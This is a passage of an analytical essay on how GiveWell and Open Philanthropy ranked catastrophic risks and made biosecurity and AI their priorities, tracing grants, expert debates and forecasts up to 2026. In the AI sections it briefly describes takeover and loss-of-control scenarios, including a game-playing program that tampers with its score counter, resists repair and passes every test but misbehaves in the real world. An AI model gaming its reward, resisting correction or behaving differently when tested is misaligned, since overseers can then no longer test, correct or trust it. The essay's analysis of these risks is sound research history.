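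| Nuclear weapons | 3 | 3, unlikely soon | High | Medium |
| Food security | 3 | 3, unlikely soon | Medium-low | Medium |
| Engineered microorganisms (environmental risks) | Undecided | 3, unlikely soon | Probably moderate-low | Still under study |
| Climate change | 4 | 4, unlikely soon | Medium-high | Medium |
| Volcanoes | 4 | 4, unlikely soon | Low | Low |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | 4 | 4, unlikely soon | Medium-low | Medium-low |
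| Asteroids | 5 | 5, unlikely soon | Low | Low |
| Antibiotic resistance | 5 | 5, unlikely soon | Low | Low |
| Disaster shelters | 5 | 5, unlikely soon | Medium-low | Medium-low |

The largest change was to AI. In March GiveWell was only monitoring the field and rated the need for a specialist as low. By September it had begun a trial with a contractor and raised that rating to medium. Geoengineering and geomagnetic storms were still numbered 2, but GiveWell now considered every cause below the top two unlikely to be a near-term priority.

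Other changes were smaller. GiveWell stopped looking out for exceptional grants on volcanoes and lowered its danger rating for atomically precise manufacturing from medium to medium-low. Roodman had finished his report on geomagnetic storms, and GiveWell changed its goal there from checking whether power grid research needed money to funding that research, though it said only that it might look into this "at some point".

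GiveWell considered funding opportunities as well as danger when it set its priorities. It rated nuclear war much more dangerous than a geomagnetic storm but gave nuclear war a lower priority because it saw few good opportunities that other funders had missed. Geomagnetic storms offered relatively strong opportunities, and work on them hardly needed a specialist. Antibiotic resistance also offered relatively strong opportunities, but GiveWell could not see how it would lead to a disaster on either level.

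### Does a catastrophe short of extinction matter as much?

Beckstead wrote his post to answer people who cared most about the very long-term future and therefore wanted to focus almost entirely on Level 2 events. He associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. On this view, humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, so even a disaster that killed billions would change its long-term prospects little.

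Beckstead accepted their concern for the far future but argued for a "dual focus" on both levels. For every risk he knew of, except possibly AI, a Level 1 event was much more likely than a Level 2 event, and civilisation might never fully recover from a Level 1 event. To take invented numbers, if Level 1 events were 100 times as likely and civilisation never fully recovered from 1% of them, the two levels would threaten the long-term future equally. He gave no figures himself, but he guessed that the two threats were roughly comparable.

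The argument depends on the chance of recovery. Beckstead thought recovery more likely than not, but he saw little basis for confidence. Historians disagree about why science and industry took off in the last few centuries and whether this was inevitable. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed no more than about 5% of the world's population. The Black Death killed at least 17%, but it came before rapid progress began. If a disaster struck the few places where most innovative science happens, progress might stall for decades, or an authoritarian state might become dominant.

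He also considered whether a Level 1 event might help by serving as a warning, but he doubted it because people tend to prepare for the kind of disaster they have just had. People often cite the 1918 influenza to argue for biosecurity, but it did much less to warn people about nuclear weapons.

Nobody can test these guesses about recovery, but GiveWell's choice of biosecurity and AI as its top two causes did not depend on them. Those two were the only causes it rated high on both levels, so they would have come first under either view.

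### Biosecurity after the ranking

Open Philanthropy's *Program Officer, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* advertised for a biosecurity specialist, with a starting budget of $10–15 million a year. In 2016, Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that a candidate had accepted the job. He hoped to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants over the next year, and AI was the only other catastrophic risk he planned to prioritise.

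Open Philanthropy's *New Team Members* introduced the new specialist, Jaime Yassif, a former science adviser at the US Department of Defense. She managed about $40 million in grants, according to *Jaime M. Yassif, Ph.D* (2021), a biography from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). That is nearly as much as the Sloan Foundation spent on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010. The biography says the grants "rebuilt the field", but NTI employed her by then and had received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2017 and 2018.

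Open Philanthropy (2017) made the largest early grant, giving the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security $16 million over three years. In September 2019, a few months before COVID-19 appeared, the centre received another $19.5 million (Good Ventures, *CHS — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks (2019)*).

In the March 2015 sheet, GiveWell put the chance of a major natural pandemic in the next 100 years at more than 50%. COVID-19 came within five years, but GiveWell did not define "major", and whether the virus had a natural origin is still in dispute. Even if COVID-19 counts, it barely tests the forecast, because "more than 50%" covers everything from slightly better than even odds to near certainty. A steady risk of 50% per century implies about a 3% chance of a pandemic in the first five years, and a risk of 95% implies about 14%. An early pandemic favours the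 higher figure, but a single event is too little evidence to settle on it, or to rule out a forecast of 40%.

Another reason biosecurity ranked at the top was the possibility of much worse events. COVID-19 caused around 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to a World Health Organization figure that *For the Good of the Globe* cites. A Level 1 event would kill hundreds of millions. Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023), in *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, called the pandemic a "warning shot", and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes it as far from a worst case.

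The programme has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports biosecurity grants of $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. The emphasis has moved from natural outbreaks to engineered ones. In this year's call for proposals, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop and that well-meaning scientists might create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

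GiveWell had come across mirror organisms in 2015. In the September sheet, it listed them among engineered microorganisms that might harm the environment, and it expected to conclude that the risk was low.

### What became of geoengineering

In 2015 the project gave $500,000 to the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, which helps developing countries take part in decisions about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. Open Philanthropy's *Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative General Support* explains the grant. By the time it was published, the project had decided to focus mainly on biosecurity and AI. GiveWell's September update had reported no new evidence against geoengineering, and the sheet still described the opportunities as "possibly very strong".

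Grants for geoengineering nevertheless continued until at least 2022, and several were larger than the first. In May 2016 Open Philanthropy paid $76,234 for a meeting of academics, while noting that the subject was not one of its primary focus areas (*American University — Forum for Climate Engineering Assessment*). In 2017 it gave Harvard $2.5 million to help found a research programme (Open Philanthropy, 2017), $776,095 for legal research (*UCLA — Climate Engineering Governance*, 2017), and another $2 million to the governance initiative (*Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative — General Support (2017)*).

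The initiative later became the Degrees Initiative. Open Philanthropy gave it $5 million in 2021 and then raised the grant to $7 million, the figure now in *The Degrees Initiative — General Support (2021)*. Open Philanthropy also gave $200,000 in 2022 to help start a new organisation (*American University — Solar Geoengineering Initiative*).

These grants total about $13 million between 2015 and 2022, or less than $2 million a year. In 2014 GiveWell had thought a serious commitment to one cause would take at least $5 million a year. Open Philanthropy still considered the governance of solar geoengineering largely neglected when it made the 2021 grant, so other donors had not already met the need for funding.

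## How did artificial intelligence go from a mention to a major priority?

GiveWell's general report on catastrophic risks mentioned intelligent machines as a conceivable threat and listed a few groups working on it, but GiveWell published no separate report on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2013 or 2014. One followed in August 2015, and AI became a major priority in May 2016. Karnofsky had known the argument for worrying about AI since 2007. He took years to act on it, mainly because hardly any computer scientists seemed to share the worry and he assumed they had good reasons.

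### The 2012 critique

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, thought that an AI far more intelligent than people would reshape the world to suit whatever goal its designers had given it. It thought the AI would wipe out humanity in pursuit of almost any goal written without great care. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, whose goal would be compatible with what people want.

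Readers kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell did not recommend it. He imagined that the institute had built its Friendly AI and that 100 brilliant, experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

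Karnofsky preferred what he called "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. He thought that nearly all software worked as a tool and that very advanced AI could too. A good enough tool might even help people design a safe agent. He accused the institute of ignoring this option and so making the danger worse.

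Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, accepted much of the criticism of its management. He thought the tool argument was wrong but admitted that the institute had not answered it clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier than that of a safe agent. Another commenter, a systems administrator, described letting a program act with as little human input as possible once it answers a question reliably. Companies now sell AI agents that do much the same for their customers, which supports this point.

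Karnofsky also had a reason that did not depend on the technical details. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (September 2016), he recalls that the institute's lack of impressive endorsements mattered most to him. He assumed that the real experts had strong counterarguments but were not bothering to make them. His best guess was that these involved the difference between tools and agents.

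### Looking for the missing counterargument

In October 2013 Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, joined them. MIRI (2014) summarizes their disagreements. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might fill the universe with smiling faces because it aimed for those instead of human happiness. Steinhardt and Amodei found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that only answers questions.

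Karnofsky thought many of the hardest safety problems would be easier to solve later, with help from better AI tools. Yudkowsky replied that there might not be time, and that an AI able to help that much might not be safe.

At their next meeting, in January 2014, they agreed on more than their public argument had suggested. According to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on dangers such as bioterrorism and AI. Karnofsky answered, "less than Good Ventures has". But he complained that many people relied on "Pascal's mugging", the argument that a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else, without checking whether anyone was already working on the problem. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser agreed that this mattered.

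GiveWell began a shallow investigation of AI that month and published notes from interviews with three senior computer scientists. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the least worried. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he said that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that computer viruses and data privacy were more serious problems. He also saw few incentives for researchers to build an AI that might threaten society.

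Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of a leading AI textbook, wanted people to address the risks now. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he points out that progress had sped up and that even a marginal improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars. This weakens Mitchell's point about incentives, because ordinary competition could produce a dangerous machine even if nobody wanted one. Russell thought his colleagues had stayed silent because the subject sounded like science fiction, some of them took it as an attack on their field, and they had no technical framework for studying it.

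Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University saw no evidence that AI was likely to improve itself in a runaway chain reaction. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he mentioned an AI assistant that could run for only about a week before filling its disks. That limit came from the hardware and methods of the time, so it is weak evidence about later systems. He would still have welcomed foundation funding for meetings on AI safety, and he thought research grants would draw academics to the subject.

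None of the three gave GiveWell a strong argument that safety work would be useless. Berger and Karnofsky still disagreed about AI when Berger published his list of priorities in June 2014. Berger was inclined to defer to most experts, who did not seem worried. Karnofsky thought the stakes justified work even if the odds of disaster were low. He was trying to find out whether the field's inactivity reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now". He guessed that it did not, and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right.

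That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the book *Superintelligence*, which argued for taking the danger seriously. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it, because its message was so close to MIRI's. But the book drew a lot of positive attention, and Russell agreed with its central concern. Karnofsky noticed that none of the AI researchers who criticised it used his argument about tools.

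### The conference, the letter and the first grant

GiveWell paused its investigation when its staff learned that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new volunteer-run group in Boston, was planning a conference on AI. They decided to send people, hoping to get a clearer sense of the arguments. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and led to an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Russell drafted the letter and was the first to sign it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

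The letter was so broad that people could sign it without accepting Bostrom's argument, and Karnofsky did not treat it as an endorsement. He changed his mind because the strong counterarguments he had expected appeared in neither the letter nor reports from the conference.

GiveWell also argued that if the letter's signatories believed people might lose control of advanced AI, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they did not believe it but signed without saying so, GiveWell concluded that they had not thought hard about the question, which was also a reason for concern. This second part of the argument is weak, because someone who signed because they wanted safer self-driving cars may have had good reasons for dismissing the larger fear and seen no need to give them.

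After the conference, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research. This made the subject more respectable, but Karnofsky worried that it was no longer neglected. FLI planned to award about $6 million of the money through an open competition and received nearly 300 applications, with requests totaling nearly $100 million.

The size of that response helped address his worry. Howie Lempel reviewed the first-round applications with help from Amodei, by then an adviser to the project, and they concluded that FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the project settled on a grant of $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the review panel considered strongest. FLI funded 37 projects in all.

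GiveWell acknowledged that there were significantly fewer very strong proposals than FLI's estimate had implied. It also noted that FLI had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, which may have led some leading institutions to withdraw. GiveWell thought this might partly explain why the winners included little work on deep learning, the method behind most of the progress in AI since then.

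It also disclosed many personal ties. One applicant was a paid adviser to the project and a friend of several staff members. Two proposals came from MIRI, whose director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. An outside panel judged the proposals, which limited the effect of these ties on the choice of winners, but the panel did not decide whether AI safety deserved the money.

### The report of August 2015

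GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) carries the same warning about limited vetting as the other shallow investigations, although staff had been discussing the subject for years. It covers two main dangers.

One risk is loss of control. In GiveWell's main example, taken from Bostrom, an AI that runs a paperclip factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. The AI might understand perfectly well what people want but still cause harm, because it pursues a goal that leaves out nearly everything they care about.

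The other danger is misuse. Governments could use AI for mass surveillance, and attackers could use it to break into computer systems. If one country expected another to automate its military strategy, nuclear deterrence might become less stable. Amodei told GiveWell that this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI. GiveWell thought misuse might matter as much as loss of control, the risk that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had concentrated on.

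GiveWell gave several reasons to worry about advanced AI. Humans dominate other species largely because of their intelligence, and the gap between humans and their recent ancestors may be small on an absolute scale. Machines somewhat more intelligent than humans could therefore have very large effects. Engineers can show that a bridge is safe because it has only a few tasks, but an advanced AI would have many. Its abilities might also change too fast for engineers to make it safe by trial and error. Researchers had also made much more progress on teaching machines facts than on giving them suitable goals.

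There were also reasons for doubt. People could lose control of an AI only if it had very broad abilities and acted as an agent, and narrower systems or tools might transform the world first. An AI with a bad goal might only tamper with its own reward signal. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone.

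GiveWell decided that the danger was plausible and the stakes high enough to justify preparing, but it did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe. It had looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing and found none that convinced it. It thought an Edge.org discussion of Bostrom's book broadly represented the opposing case. Many of the critics in that discussion imagined conscious machines driven by negative emotions, which was not what Bostrom feared.

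GiveWell's reply to those critics is fair, but the main text of the report leaves out the doubts GiveWell had heard directly. It describes Russell's concerns but not Mitchell's forecast of 20 to 40 years or Dietterich's scepticism about runaway improvement.

The report relies heavily on Amodei, then at Baidu, and Steinhardt, then a PhD student. They suggested research topics such as teaching AI systems to learn human values and to recognise when they might be wrong. GiveWell believed such work could reduce the danger, largely on the basis of its own intuition and theirs. According to Open Philanthropy's copy of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Amodei also reviewed the section on misuse. Both men knew the technology well, but they had been discussing the subject with Karnofsky since at least 2013, so they were not an independent check on his thinking.

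GiveWell thought calling for regulation would be premature because people didn't understand the risks or the policy options well enough. It acknowledged that funding the field might lead to bad regulation, but guessed that funding was more likely to reduce that risk. It reasoned that careful study would improve any rules governments eventually made, and that technical work might make rules seem less necessary by showing that computer scientists were taking the problem seriously.

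The staff also considered whether early work would be wasted. They thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and by then other people might understand the problems better and do the important work. But a research field takes years to build, and the risks might arrive sooner. In a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller, many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that within 10 years machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

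### Karnofsky's case of May 2016

In the year after the conference Karnofsky came to expect powerful AI sooner. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Open Philanthropy's Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more concrete definition, which a system could meet in any of these ways:

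- It could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology that causes such a change.
- It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at a similar cost to human workers.
- It could itself be the technology that causes the change, as an advanced surveillance system or autonomous weapon might.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support this figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. For comparison, he thought meat grown from stem cells had at most a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat in the same period.

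He gave limited weight to surveys, because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. In the survey he found most useful, the median date researchers gave for a 10% chance of machines that could do most jobs was 2024, and the mean was 2034. He relied more on detailed discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, a researcher at Google. They and three others had listed the main abilities that AI still lacked. The list did not look especially long, and a few breakthroughs as general as deep learning might provide many of them.

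In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which shares its main title with the 2015 report, Karnofsky rated AI on the project's three criteria. He called its importance extremely high, its neglectedness high and its tractability reasonable. He planned to commit mainly senior staff time at first, because he saw few grants ready to make.

His biggest doubt had long been tractability, because he thought future AI would work so differently from current systems that safety research done in advance would be useless. This concern was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and he had learned of specific problems that researchers could already study. For example, a program that learns to play a video game by maximising its score might become capable enough to tamper with the score counter and resist attempts to repair it. Such a program could pass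 every test and still misbehave once it had access to the real world.

Karnofsky listed his own reservations: talk of danger could lead to alarmist media coverage and then to bad regulation, AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves, and catastrophic accidents might be fairly easy to prevent. He did not think such accidents were likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions.

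### The objections

The most obvious objection is that Karnofsky relied on a small group of friends. He admitted that his three main advisers were early in their careers and did not represent the field, and that he might be in an "echo chamber", but said nobody else was available for such long, speculative discussions. The project also sought conversations with 35 other researchers, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and held 25. Most of those with an opinion were generally supportive. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably overstates the field's support.

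Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said that working to stop AI from turning evil was like fighting overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky accepted that some forms of AI might be centuries away, but he could find no systematic argument for Ng's view and knew that many researchers disagreed with it. Others pointed out that AI researchers had been too optimistic before. Karnofsky replied that the clearest example of this ended in the 1970s and that forecasts since then had been fairly cautious.

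In September 2016, Karnofsky wrote that his old reasoning had been wrong because no academic field was truly expert in the risks of advanced AI. He would now give less weight to a lack of expert endorsements and more to arguments that effective altruists took seriously. This fits what he had found, but if nobody counts as an expert, it is harder for outsiders to show that the people already worried are wrong. In his favour, he had made testable predictions and changed his mind when the reaction to Bostrom's book contradicted them.

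He also had technical reasons for giving up the tool argument. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, so Yudkowsky's doubts at the 2013 meeting now looked better founded.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Ten years after the August 2015 report, machines still could not do most human jobs. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent matched or beat a human professional on 2.5% of them. This does not refute the surveyed researchers' forecast, since an event with a 10% chance usually does not happen.

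Progress since then has been very fast. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% on the same index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the evaluator METR, found that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR's tasks are mostly software, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely, so neither shows that AI can do most jobs. But Karnofsky's 20 years run until 2036, and his 10%, which he gave as a minimum, now looks low.

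GiveWell's view that the largest risks were at least a couple of decades away is harder to judge. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress than many of his colleagues do, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. That would fit GiveWell's estimate, but the recent pace of progress suggests an earlier date. An earlier date would strengthen the case for having started in 2015, although research that largely missed deep learning may have helped less than its funders hoped.

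### The money and the advisers

Open Philanthropy soon made much larger grants. In 2017 it gave $30 million over three years to OpenAI, about 25 times the FLI grant, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. This year Coefficient Giving announced that it was urgently scaling up its work on AI.

Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic, which Amodei runs, and Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* notes that Karnofsky left in 2024. He joined Anthropic the following year and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Several of the people behind the 2016 decision now work for a company that builds the technology they warned about. Amodei and Olah already worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, when they advised Karnofsky on the forecast, but as founders of Anthropic they probably have a much larger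 financial interest in AI.

Amodei now wants the kind of regulation that GiveWell considered premature in 2015. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training runs, though he opposes a general pause.
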